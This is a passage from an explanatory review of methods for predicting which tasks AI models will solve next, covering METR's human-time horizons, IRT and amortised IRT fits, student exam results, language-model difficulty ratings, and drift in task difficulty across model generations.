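Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption of a straight line. They used results from 26 AI models on METR's newer suite of 228 tasks, grouped into 79 families of related tasks. As a baseline, they used a version of METR's formula with one slope for all AI models, which METR (2026) had tried in a March note on modelling assumptions. This baseline already predicted success on new tasks better than METR's standard formula on 11 of 12 measures.

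Their simpler alternative replaces log human time with a flexible curve f that can rise quickly in some places and slowly in others:

P = σ(β(θ − f(log t))).

All the AI models share the same curve. METR (2026) had suggested a similar approach in January, writing that its two-parameter curve was too rigid to fit high and low success rates separately and that some kind of spline (a smooth curve built from joined pieces) would be better. When METR tried splines, it gave each AI model its own, and they did not beat the shared-slope version. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because each model had its own curve.

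Their fuller alternative is an explanatory IRT model, meaning one in which known features of a task help to explain its difficulty. It works as follows:

1. Each task has a difficulty b, and the chance of success is σ(β(θ − b)), as in the Rasch model.
2. The difficulty is a sum: b = f(log t) + family effect + task effect. The curve f gives the average difficulty of tasks with human time t. Related tasks share a family effect, and the task effect is specific to one task. The fit also estimates how large these effects tend to be at each human time.
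3. An extra parameter allows repeated runs of one AI model on one task to agree more often than θ and b imply.
4. The program estimates the difficulties from the AI results and the current curve, refits the curve to those difficulties, and repeats until the estimates settle.
5. To predict success on a new task, it averages over the family and task effects that a task of that length might have.

The second step lets AI results correct the difficulty of an individual task, which METR's formula does not allow. It also breaks the tie between unsolved tasks, because each one starts from the difficulty that its length suggests. An unsolved 20-hour task will normally rank as harder than an unsolved two-hour one. The ranking of unsolved tasks therefore depends almost entirely on human time and task family, and is only as reliable as they are.

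Nguyen and Fithian tested both alternatives by cross-validation. They divided the task families into five groups, fitted the curves on four, predicted the results on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been predicted. They kept each family together so that near-copies of a test task couldn't help the prediction. Two of their four scores, the log score and the Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted chance and the result), measure how good the predicted probabilities are. The other two measure how well the 50% and 80% horizons separate successes from failures. They calculated each score with three ways of weighting the tasks, and both alternatives did better than the baseline on all 12 resulting measures.

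The measures all score the same predictions, so a result of 12 out of 12 is weaker evidence than 12 independent results would be. For most individual AI models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero. Much of the overall improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. For the strongest AI models, the new curves are nearly the same as the old one, so the better fit changes estimates of past progress more than predictions for current AI models.

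### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

The gain is concentrated in that generation because difficulty doesn't rise evenly with human time. It rises almost linearly with the log of human time for tasks under 2 minutes and for tasks over 30 minutes, but is nearly flat in between. In METR's suite, a 25-minute task is on average hardly more difficult for AI than a 3-minute one. Tasks in this range still differ in difficulty, but human time barely predicts which are harder, so the percentages in the table above are too optimistic for them.

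Because of the flat stretch, an AI model with a 3-minute horizon needs only a small gain in ability to reach 30 minutes. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger gain, even though both steps are tenfold increases and have the same height on METR's logarithmic chart. For some AI models with horizons in this range, the new estimates lie outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals.

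METR's published horizons are nevertheless an excellent measure of general ability, even where they are wrong about the length of task that an AI model can complete. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities θ from their IRT fit to match METR's horizons, the rescaled abilities agreed with them almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the fit's own horizons did. The horizons measure ability well because METR's straight line averages over the whole range of tasks.

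Nguyen and Fithian propose two diagnostic plots for checking whether human time, or any other proxy for difficulty, is a suitable unit for a benchmark. The first shows each task's estimated difficulty against its human time, with a fitted curve and a reference line. This line has the slope at which human time would account for half of the variation in difficulty. Where the curve is much flatter than the line, other properties of the tasks matter more than human time. In METR's suite, human time tracks difficulty well overall but poorly between 2 and 30 minutes.

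The second plot shows each AI model's predicted success rate, by release date, on tasks of fixed lengths from 15 seconds to 16 hours. If the lines for two lengths are far apart, length is a good predictor. The lines for 4 and 15 minutes lie close together, so an AI model whose horizon goes from 4 to 15 minutes has improved only slightly at tasks of any length.

Flat or steep stretches could also appear beyond 30 hours, where METR has no tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why new, longer tasks should continue the straight line. Many forecasts therefore depend on an extrapolation from shorter work when they rank a three-day task as easier than a three-week task.

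### What unanimous runs show

The figures from Nguyen and Fithian mentioned earlier, 83% unanimous runs where human time predicts about 60%, also show how much human time misses. If the chance of success on one run is p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed or all fail is

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an AI model has probability p of solving a task on each independent run, the chance that six runs all succeed or all fail is 53% when p is 0.9 and 3% when p is 0.5. A formula based on human time predicts too few of these unanimous results because it assigns a p near one half to every task near the model's horizon.

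The true chances of success must therefore be closer to 0 or 1 than human time implies. Suppose an AI model succeeds on half of its attempts at two-hour tasks because its chance is 95% on half of these tasks and 5% on the other half. All six runs of a task would then have the same result 74% of the time.

This pattern could arise because a task is unusually easy or hard for every AI model, or for only one of them. A task might be easy or hard for all models because it needs a common or a rare skill. The difference matters for forecasting because a difficulty that all models share will probably carry over to the next one, while a peculiarity of one model may disappear. Unanimous runs alone are not enough to tell which cause applies. The IRT fit allows for both, through the task effect and the extra agreement between runs. Kwa and colleagues found a correlation of 0.38 between AI models' deviations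 from the time-based prediction, which suggests that some of the difficulty is shared and much of it is not.

Repeated runs of the same AI model tend to agree, so six failures by one model are much weaker evidence of difficulty than failures by six different models. Nguyen and Fithian therefore give less weight to repeated runs in their fit.

The 2PL fit of Liu and colleagues shows the same contrast. It gives METR's tasks a discrimination of 3.92, far above GDPval's 1.10. At that discrimination, an AI model has a 97% chance of success on a task 0.85 units easier than its 50% point, the equivalent of halving the human time. METR's curve, with its average slope of 0.6 per doubling, gives only 65% for a task half as long as the horizon. Part of this difference is artificial, because Liu and colleagues reduced each set of runs to one success or failure, which makes curves look steeper. The rest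 is what one would expect if an AI model's chance of success falls fairly sharply as difficulty rises, but human time is a poor measure of that difficulty.

### Bad timing or different tasks

Some of the scatter may come from errors in the human times, and measuring those times more accurately would remove that part. Scatter would remain among tasks that take people equally long but differ in difficulty for AI.

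*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, February 2026) fitted an IRT model in which the difficulty of each task varies around a straight line in log human time. In the discussion under the post, Moss described a sizeable proportion of tasks as equivalent in difficulty to tasks 22 times as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes on tasks picked at random from those of a given length. The second figure is lower because the hard tasks in a random selection lower the success rate from 80% by more than the easy ones can raise it. METR's own estimate was about 15 minutes.

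A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar analysis had produced 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. The results probably disagreed because the analyses handled tasks differently when the human time was an expert's estimate. Moss had treated all human times as exact, so errors in the estimates counted as differences in difficulty, while the statistician had fitted tasks with measured and estimated times separately. He recalled hearing that, where both figures existed, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. Errors of that size would account for a good deal of scatter. Moss found this explanation plausible, and the original post had already warned that treating the times as known made the results look too certain.

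For METR's longest tasks, nearly all the times are estimates, so nobody can yet say how much of the scatter there is real.

### Video, science questions and computer use

Human time matches model difficulty better on software tasks than on some others. When METR applied its method to other benchmarks in 2025, the match failed most clearly on questions about videos. On the benchmark Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, accuracy would not fall to 50% until videos were more than 1,000 minutes long. On LVBench, another video benchmark, video length barely affected success.

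Much of a long video is irrelevant to any one question, so METR also used CG-Bench, whose annotations mark the parts of the video needed for each question. METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by about 0.9 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval included zero. METR's explanation is that a question about a long video needs no more reasoning steps than a question about a short one.

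The video result is weaker evidence against human time than it may seem, because METR used the length of the video instead of measuring how long people took. A person can skip through an hour-long video and answer in a few minutes. METR acknowledges this and says that real human times might predict better. The result does show that a convenient substitute for human time can fail as a predictor even when it is itself a duration. Price also failed on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, where the success of OpenAI's o1 had no significant correlation with what the jobs paid.

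GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is a fairer test because two experts recorded a time for each question. The relation between time and success looked strong for GPT-4 Turbo and weak for the much better Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the data were noisy. METR saw the relation weaken as models neared the maximum score. If this holds for other benchmarks, human time is better at predicting which questions AI will solve first than which it will solve last. Some of the last failures may be due to wrong answer keys, which METR suggested checking for with an IRT analysis.

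Human time can also understate differences in difficulty. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, models' success rates fell much more steeply with human time than on METR's tasks. METR had assumed that easy problems typically take 8 minutes and hard ones 40 minutes, or five times as long. Hard problems would have to take about 40 times as long as easy ones for the slope to match that of METR's own tasks, which METR thinks is unlikely. The hard problems are probably harder in ways that have little to do with length.

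Ranking tasks from different fields by human time is riskier still. As of March 2025, horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks. A leading AI model at that time would usually have completed a 30-minute programming task but failed a 5-minute task that involved clicking through an unfamiliar program, even though human time ranks the programming task as harder. In one sample of failures on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, more than 75% involved inaccurate mouse clicks, which people hardly notice as a difficulty. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Forecasters therefore need to convert human time to difficulty separately for each field.

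### Ordinary work

The broadest test so far found that human time predicts very little. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) drew 6,648 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. They turned these into 12,078 concrete cases and collected written answers from 41 AI models. People with experience in the occupation estimated how long each case would take and rated five answers to it. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits, and 60% met that standard.

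In Mertens and colleagues' data, success fell only slightly as human time increased. A tenfold increase lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, which takes the success rate from 60% to about 53%. They calculated a drop of 1.08 for the same increase in METR's data. Their own slope is about 0.08 per doubling of human time, well below the 0.25 at which METR considers a relation too weak to define a horizon. Fitting each AI model separately did not produce systematically steeper curves.

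The same data show how misleading an R² can be. When Mertens and colleagues sorted the cases into ten groups by length and averaged the results within each, a straight line accounted for 91% of the variation between groups (an R² of 0.91). For individual ratings, the corresponding measure was about 0.005. Longer cases are a little harder on average, but a case's length hardly helps to predict whether an AI model will succeed on it.

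Subject matter alone does not explain the difference from METR's results. For computer and mathematical occupations, the slope was −0.29, about the same as overall. The slope was steepest for personal care and service, at −0.39. It was statistically indistinguishable from zero in about half of the job families, including legal work and healthcare.

Errors in the human times would flatten the relation, and these times are workers' estimates, nearly all made after the workers had seen the AI answers. Mertens and colleagues tested this explanation by adding random errors to simulated times. The typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to reduce a slope of 1.08 to 0.27. They consider errors that large implausible, so errors in the times are unlikely to fully explain the shallow slope.

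Disagreement among raters could also flatten the slope. If raters sometimes accept poor answers and reject good ones, success rates for tasks of all lengths move towards the middle. Random mistakes in a yes-or-no outcome generally weaken its relation to anything else, though Mertens and colleagues think that noise in the ratings does little harm to their estimates.

The more serious concern is that the tasks given to the AI models left out much of what makes long work slow for a person, such as gathering information, dealing with colleagues and working through files. GPT-5 wrote each case as a description of about 150 words that contained all the necessary information, and the AI models could answer in at most 700 words. Yet a tenth of the cases had estimated human times of 25 hours or more. Mertens and colleagues point out that the word limit should have hurt performance on the longest tasks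 most, which would make the slope steeper, but removing the laborious parts of long tasks would make it shallower.

The study is therefore strong evidence about self-contained written work but much weaker evidence about long projects in which an AI model has to act, check the results and recover from mistakes. For this kind of written work, occupation predicted success better than human time did. Success rates ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. At the average slope of success against human time, tasks would have to differ several hundredfold in human time to produce a difference that large.

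## Other predictors: exam results, ratings and task content

For ordinary written work, occupation predicted AI success better than the time people take, so other facts about a task may also help to rank it before any AI model tries it. Researchers have tested school grades, students' exam results, difficulty ratings by language models, and the content of the task. Exam results and ratings predict AI success only weakly. Task content predicts it better, at least for programming, when researchers use past AI results to learn which features matter.

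### Grade levels, lengths and expert ratings

Kordi and colleagues estimated question difficulty from Rasch fits to the results of thousands of AI models, then compared the estimates with labels people had given the same questions. For ARC, a set of school science questions, the labels were the school grade, an expert's rating from 1 to 3, and two scales for the kind of thinking a question requires. They also compared difficulty with the lengths of questions and answers and, for mathematics, the number of steps in the solution. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match, near 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other.

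Most of these labels were poor predictors. The correlations on ARC were positive but weak, and most of those on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, were near zero or negative. The highest correlations on any benchmark were 0.56, for answer length on a set of competition mathematics problems (MATH), and 0.49, for the number of steps on a set of school word problems (GSM8K). Neither label predicted difficulty consistently across benchmarks. The number of steps had a correlation of −0.08 with difficulty on MATH, and answer length had one of −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, where questions with longer answers tended to be slightly easier.

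Kordi and colleagues conclude that people and language models find different questions hard, but their evidence supports a narrower conclusion because none of these labels measures how people performed. A grade level shows which pupils a question is meant for, and a good test for any grade includes questions that most of those pupils can answer. Labels with three or four levels also give hundreds of questions the same rank, which limits how closely the labels can match any finer ranking.

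### Students' exam results

A more direct test requires the share of students who got each question wrong. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) collects 664 mathematics questions from South Korea's college entrance exam, covering 2014 to 2025. For 339 of them, an education platform had published error rates from hundreds of thousands of students. Park and colleagues turned the multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones to rule out lucky guesses, then tested 34 families of AI models with and without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering.

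AI accuracy followed the students' order when they sorted the questions into three groups:

| Students who got the question wrong | Questions | AI accuracy without extended reasoning | AI accuracy with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | 148 | 45.7% | 83.0% |
| 51% to 75% | 113 | 32.5% | 69.7% |
| 76% or more | 78 | 25.3% | 58.6% |

The match was much looser for individual questions. The students' error rate accounted for 27% of the variation in AI accuracy without extended reasoning and 18% with it. If both measures follow bell curves, then in a random pair of questions, the one that more students failed is also harder for AI models about 67% of the time without reasoning and 64% with it. The exam designers' own judgement, expressed as 3 or 4 points for each of these questions, predicted AI accuracy even less well. The points accounted for 15% of the variation without reasoning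 and 5% with it.

These figures may understate the relation somewhat. The platform publishes no error rates for the 2-point questions, which are generally the easiest, and leaving them out narrows the range of difficulty, which lowers any correlation. The change of format could also have made some questions harder for AI models than they were for students, who could choose from a list. But the three groups were in the same order on the 136 questions that had always required a short answer. Because the exams are public, the models may have memorised some answers. Park and colleagues found no drop in accuracy on the 2025 exam, which students sat after GPT-5's training data ended, so simple memorisation probably does not explain the results.

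Student results become less useful for predicting AI errors as models approach full marks. When GPT-5.1 answered without reasoning, its error rate rose by 7.4 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the students' error rate. With reasoning, it rose by only 1.4 points. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 99.4%, which leaves almost no failures to predict. METR found that human time also became a less useful predictor on GPQA Diamond as models approached full marks.

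The students' error rates also cannot distinguish between the hardest questions. At least 93% of students failed each of 23 questions. With reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, a family of models that read images and text, solved six of these, and a version a quarter of its size solved nine. Both models solved only four of the same questions.

The gains from extended reasoning do not follow the order of difficulty for students either. Park and colleagues measured how much reasoning reduced the share of questions on which an AI model did worse than the students. For GPT-5.1, the reduction was 18 percentage points larger in the hardest group of questions than in the easiest, but for GPT-5 it was 4 points smaller. Yet the two models reached almost the same accuracy at their highest reasoning settings, 93% and 94%.

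Student results predict AI accuracy better when combined with other facts about a question. Park and colleagues combined students' error rate on a nationwide exam with the question's point value, subject, text length and whether it included a figure. These five factors accounted for about 42% of the variation in AI accuracy with reasoning. Leaving out the error rate lowered that figure by 11 percentage points, and leaving out text length, which is much easier to obtain, lowered it by 9.

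Student and AI difficulty match more closely in some studies of other exams than in others. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, describe an experiment in which researchers fitted the Rasch model to the answers of 65 language models. The resulting difficulties correlated at 0.35 with those for students. Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, cite another experiment in which difficulties from a varied group of language models correlated highly with those for students. The match probably depends on the exam and on which AI models take it, so a forecaster would have to check it for each kind of question.

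### Asking a language model how hard a question is

Exam boards usually find out how hard a new question is by trying it on students, which is slow and expensive. A language model could rate the question in seconds. Most studies of this idea check the ratings against difficulty for students, and even ratings that match it would be only an indirect guide to difficulty for AI models.

Brant and colleagues asked ten language models to rate the difficulty of 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 1 to 10. They compared the ratings with the exam's official difficulties, which come from a 3PL model fitted to students' answers. They tried up to eight prompts per model, from a bare instruction to a list of criteria that the model had to consider first.

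The ratings gave some information about which questions were harder. With each model's best prompt, the rank correlation between its ratings and the official difficulties ranged from 0.10 for Llama 3 to 0.37 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the values follow bell curves, the models would put a random pair of questions in the right order roughly 53% to 63% of the time. Llama 3 also had the smallest typical error, 1.40 points, but only because it rated most questions near the middle of the scale. Giving every question the average difficulty would have produced a smaller error, 1.19 points, without ranking the questions at all.

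All ten models underestimated the difficulty of the questions, by an average of about one point for most of them, 1.8 for GPT-4o and 3 for OpenAI's o3. Adding a constant to a model's ratings would correct most of this bias without changing the order, so a forecaster who needs only a ranking can ignore it. Errors that differ between questions matter more because they can change the ranking. Brant and colleagues replaced diagrams and graphs with written descriptions, and the typical error was larger on questions that had originally included such images.

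Wang and colleagues found a bias that a constant correction cannot remove. They used 1,443 multiple-choice questions from a reading and writing test for college admission, each officially labelled easy, medium or hard. Their main score was the quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Its penalty for calling a hard question easy is four times its penalty for calling it medium.

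GPT-4.1 did best among the language models that gave direct ratings, scoring 0.578 when Wang and colleagues set it to answer with minimal randomness. At the default setting it scored 0.447 and chose the right label 53.5% of the time. The newer reasoning models GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 recognised easy questions fairly well but were extremely poor at recognising hard ones. GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate how hard questions were for students. ConvBERT, a much smaller language model that Wang and colleagues trained on labelled questions from the same test, beat all of these with 0.625.

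Wang and colleagues suggest that as language models become more capable, they treat most questions as easy. This explanation is plausible, though the GPT-5 models differ from GPT-4.1 in more than ability. Changing one setting also moved GPT-4.1's score by 0.13, so small differences between models probably mean little. Wang and colleagues also review earlier work on medical licensing questions, which likewise found that GPT-4 struggled to rate difficulty and that small models trained for the task made smaller errors.

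These ratings imperfectly predict difficulty for students, which in turn imperfectly predicts difficulty for AI models. Suppose the correlation between ratings and student difficulty is 0.37, as in the best ENEM result, and the correlation between student difficulty and AI difficulty is 0.42, as on the Korean exam with reasoning. If ratings predict AI difficulty only through student difficulty, their correlation with AI difficulty is 0.37 × 0.42, or about 0.16. They would then put a pair of questions in the right order for AI about 55% of the time.

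The rating could do better than this if it also reflects which questions are hard for the rating model itself. GPT-5.4 tends to rate hard questions as easy, which makes it a bad judge of difficulty for students, but it might be right about which questions are easy for GPT-5.4. Neither study tested this. Brant and colleagues told the models which country the students came from, and the ratings shifted only slightly and inconsistently, so adding "for an AI model" to the prompt would probably not be enough to get ratings of difficulty for AI.

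### Learning difficulty from a task's content

Researchers can also predict difficulty without ratings, by using AI results on old tasks to learn which features make a task difficult and then checking new tasks for those features. *Reliable and Efficient*, the 2025 study of 184 language models mentioned earlier, introduced a version of this called amortised IRT.

Ordinary IRT estimates a separate difficulty for each item, so nothing it learns about one item helps with the next. Amortised IRT calculates the difficulty from the item's text. A language model first turns the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar content. If f is the embedding, the difficulty is

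b = w·f + c,

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in f, and w·f means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the products. The constant c sets the overall level. Putting this into the Rasch formula gives

P = σ(θ − w·f − c).

Fitting means searching for the abilities θ and weights w that together make the observed results most probable. To place a new question on the scale, an analyst computes its embedding and applies the same weights, without having any AI model answer it. The method is called "amortised" because the analyst collects test results once and spreads that work over all later questions.

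This approach also breaks the tie between unsolved items, because their texts differ. As in Nguyen and Fithian's explanatory IRT model, the resulting order is right only if the pattern learned on other items also holds for the unsolved ones.

### Predicting the difficulty of programming tasks

Ge and colleagues adapted amortised IRT to AI agents that write code. The text of an exam question usually contains everything that makes it hard, but a software issue may take two lines to describe and require changes across a large program. They therefore used the repository (the project's code), the tests that a repair must pass, and a reference solution as well as the issue text. Their method has five steps:

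1. Fit the Rasch model to the results of existing agents, which gives an ability for each agent and a difficulty for each task.
2. Describe each task by a list of numbers f.
3. Find the weights that best predict the difficulties from these numbers.
4. For a new task, calculate a predicted difficulty from its own numbers.
5. Put this difficulty and an agent's known ability into the Rasch formula to get the chance of success.

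The numbers in step 2 come from an embedding of the issue and the reference solution, and from 15 ratings on fixed scales. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the issue, the tests and the solution and rates 12 features, including how strongly the issue hints at a solution, how precisely it describes the error, and how complex the reference solution is. GPT-5.4 explores the repository and rates the other three: the repository's size, how widely the necessary changes are spread, and the complexity of the programming languages involved.

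Step 3 uses ridge regression, which chooses the weights w and the constant c that minimise

Σ(b − w·f − c)² + λ‖w‖².

The first term adds up the squared errors over all tasks. The second, λ times the sum of the squared weights, penalises large weights. Without this penalty, the regression could fit the old tasks almost perfectly by chance, because an embedding can contain thousands of numbers and a benchmark may have only a few hundred tasks. Ge and colleagues choose λ by testing different values on tasks left out of the fit.

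Their ratings avoid the main problem with the ENEM ratings, because no language model has to judge how hard a task is overall, or for whom. The regression estimates from AI results how much each feature matters, and if the rating model scores every task a point too low on some scale, the constant c offsets the error.

### How well the predictions work

Ge and colleagues measure how well the method predicts success by its AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that the method gave a randomly chosen successful attempt a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen failed one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. For example, if the method gave two successful attempts chances of 80% and 40%, and two failed ones 50% and 20%, the AUC would be 0.75, because all but one of the four possible pairs (40% and 50%) are in the right order.

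They tested the method on four benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, the harder SWE-bench Pro, GSO (making programs run faster) and Terminal-Bench 2.0 (work at a command line). In the first test, the method had seen results on some of a benchmark's tasks and had to predict the others. In the second, it had to predict results on a benchmark it had never seen. The table compares the best set of features with a baseline that ignores the task and uses only an average success rate, and with an upper bound, an IRT fit that had already seen the answers:

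| Test | Baseline | Task features | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks, SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.945 |
| New tasks, SWE-bench Pro | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| New tasks, GSO | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| New tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Unseen benchmark, SWE-bench Pro | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Unseen benchmark, GSO | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

The features closed a little over half of the gap between baseline and upper bound for new tasks on SWE-bench Verified, and 30% to 40% in most of the other tests. For unseen benchmarks, the ratings alone worked better than embeddings alone or the two combined, perhaps because a scale such as "how complex is the fix" means much the same thing on any benchmark. Ge and colleagues call their predictions for an unseen benchmark "a coarse first estimate".

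The upper bound is too high on some benchmarks. That model was fitted to the same results it was predicting, so it could match some of their noise. A fairer comparison is ordinary IRT fitted to some of each task's results and used to predict the rest. This reached about 0.94 on SWE-bench Verified but only 0.81 on GSO, so the 0.79 for new GSO tasks is close to the best one could hope for.

But the GSO result also depends on which model does the rating. In a separate comparison that also used embeddings, the AUC on GSO was 0.80 when Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the rating, but 0.70, no better than the baseline, when GPT-5.4 did. On the other three benchmarks, the choice changed the AUC by 0.02 or less. Ge and colleagues picked Claude Opus 4.6 after seeing these results, so their GSO figure is probably somewhat too high.

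The AUC also depends on predicting both which agents are strong and which tasks a given agent will solve. The baseline reaches 0.72 by using agent strength alone, without any information about the task. It doesn't help a forecaster who wants to know which tasks a given agent will solve, because it gives every task the same chance, so its AUC for any single agent is exactly 0.5. The improvement over the baseline is therefore more informative than the AUC itself.

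More importantly for predicting what AI will solve next, the AUC never compares two unsolved tasks, because each comparison needs one success and one failure. A method could rank all the unsolved tasks in reverse order of difficulty without lowering its AUC, as long as it ranked them above the solved ones. The regression also gets little information about their order, because the Rasch fit in step 1 leaves them tied. Checking the predicted order would require waiting for newer agents to solve some of these tasks.

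### When there is no solution to read

Some of the features require a reference solution, which an unsolved task may lack. SWE-bench tasks have one because a programmer has already fixed the issue, and GSO tasks have one because an expert has already made the program faster. An open research problem has none. To see how much each kind of information contributes, Ge and colleagues repeated the test for new tasks using only ratings, and added one source at a time:

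| Information used | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (none) | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Issue or instructions | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
| + repository | 0.797 | 0.735 | 0.713 | 0.796 |
| + tests | 0.833 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.797 |
| + solution | 0.845 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.799 |

Leaving out the solution makes predictions only slightly worse on three of the four benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the tests provide much of the information missing from the issue, and on Terminal-Bench 2.0 the instructions alone are nearly enough. This is encouraging for designers of new benchmarks, who must write tests anyway to score the results.

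GSO is the exception. Ratings made without the solution barely beat the baseline there. A GSO task shows which function needs to run faster, but its difficulty depends on which trick speeds the function up, and the trick appears only in the solution. GSO is also the hardest of the four benchmarks in Ge and colleagues' combined fit. This is only one benchmark, but the tasks that forecasters care about most may also be hard because nobody has yet found the key idea, which a description of the goal does not contain.

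A draft solution or an expert's guess at the approach could partly substitute for a missing reference solution, but a wrong guess would make the difficulty estimate wrong. Ge and colleagues tested only real reference solutions.

### Separating the model from the scaffold

Ge and colleagues also split an agent's ability into two parts, one for the AI model and one for the scaffold, and add them:

P = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − b).

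Separating the model from the scaffold helps to combine benchmarks. Two leaderboards rarely list the same combination of model and scaffold, but they often share individual models and scaffolds, which makes it possible to put task difficulties on one scale. A fit to all four benchmarks, excluding unsolved tasks, gave an average difficulty of −0.87 for SWE-bench Verified, 0.41 for SWE-bench Pro and 2.91 for GSO.

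The formula can also predict results for a new pairing of a known model with a known scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, its AUC for such pairings was 0.93, compared with 0.85 from using each task's average success rate and an upper bound of 0.95. The predicted abilities were off by 0.79 units on average, about the same error as when ability is estimated from ten randomly chosen tasks.

The estimates for individual scaffolds are less reliable because 46 of the 72 scaffolds in the combined fit appeared only once, so it is unclear whether a good result was due to the scaffold or to the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, ranks near the bottom. Ge and colleagues attribute this to Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Claude Opus 4.5 did better with several other scaffolds.

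Adding the two abilities implies that a better scaffold helps every model equally and makes every task easier by the same amount. A change of scaffold could then affect when AI solves a task but not the order in which it solves them. The evidence for this assumption is thin, because replacing the sum with the larger of the two abilities lowered the AUC for hidden results only from 0.939 to 0.937. In Batzner and colleagues' comparison, the same switch of scaffold helped one version of Claude Opus and hurt another, which contradicts simple addition. Ge and colleagues themselves warn that the assumption may fail as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds.

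The method also needs a known ability for every model, so it cannot predict results for a model that has no results yet. *Reliable and Efficient* estimated a model's ability from its training compute, but developers of commercial models often keep that figure secret. Even with a correct ability for next year's model, the predictions would be correct only if the weights learned from this year's models still describe what makes a task hard.

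## Whether the order of difficulty holds across model generations

Every method described so far estimates task difficulty with data from existing AI models or people, and relies on the same tasks being hard for later models. An analyst can check this by comparing item-level results from two generations of models. The limited direct evidence suggests that groups of easy tasks stay easier than groups of hard ones, but it gives little reason to trust the order of tasks that are close in difficulty.

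### How to test for drift

Psychometricians call it item parameter drift when an item's difficulty or discrimination changes relative to other items between cohorts of test-takers. If every item became one unit easier, the results would look the same as if every AI model had gained one unit of ability, so only uneven changes count as drift.

A test for drift has four steps:

1. Take items that both older and newer models have attempted, and fit an IRT model to each generation separately.
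2. Link the two scales through anchor items, which are items that the analyst believes have kept their difficulty.
3. Compare the two sets of difficulties, using a rank correlation for the order as a whole and the change in b for each item.
4. Work out how much disagreement estimation noise alone would produce, and subtract it.

Each fit sets its own zero, so the analyst must link the two scales before comparing difficulty values. In the Rasch model, the analyst averages b_old − b_new over the anchor items and adds the result to every newer difficulty. In the 2PL model, the analyst also rescales the newer difficulties to match the older scale. Neither step changes the order of the items, so the analyst can compute a rank correlation without anchors, but still needs them to tell which items moved and how far, or to compare generations that attempted different items.

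Choosing anchors is partly circular, because the analyst has to pick stable items before testing which items are stable. Suppose newer models had been trained on questions like the anchors, which made the anchors one unit easier. Linking the scales through these anchors would hide the change and make every other item look one unit harder. Analysts usually start with all items as anchors, drop those whose difficulty seems to have changed, and refit a few times. This works if most items are stable.

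*Growing Pains* instead uses anchor items to add new benchmarks to an existing set while holding the earlier item parameters fixed, which makes results from different times directly comparable. Fixing the parameters is convenient for tracking models, but it assumes that they do not drift, so the method cannot test whether they do.

The test covers only items on which both generations had some successes and some failures, since only those have a definite difficulty in both fits. Fewer items remain when the generations are further apart, and missing data reduces the number again. On LiveCodeBench, for example, the Stanford AIMS Lab notes that older models attempted only 713 or 880 of the 1,055 problems, and that the missing results are systematically from later problems.

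### Two items, two generations

*Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems* defines measurement invariance as the requirement that people with the same level of a trait have the same probability of any given response, whatever group they belong to. An item that violates this requirement has differential item functioning (DIF). If the groups are generations of AI models, an item with DIF has drifted.

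Suppose item X has a difficulty of 0 and item Y a difficulty of 1 for older models. For newer models, on a scale linked through anchor items, X still has a difficulty of 0 but Y has dropped to −0.5. The Rasch model gives these chances of success:

| Test-taker | Item X | Item Y |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, ability 1 | 73% | 50% |
| Newer model, ability 1 | 73% | 82% |
| Newer model, ability 2 | 88% | 92% |
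| Newer model, ability 2, if Y had not drifted | 88% | 73% |

The two models of ability 1 have the same chance of solving X but very different chances of solving Y, which is an example of DIF. The last row shows ordinary progress for comparison. Both items become easier for the stronger model and X stays easier than Y, whereas drift reverses their order.

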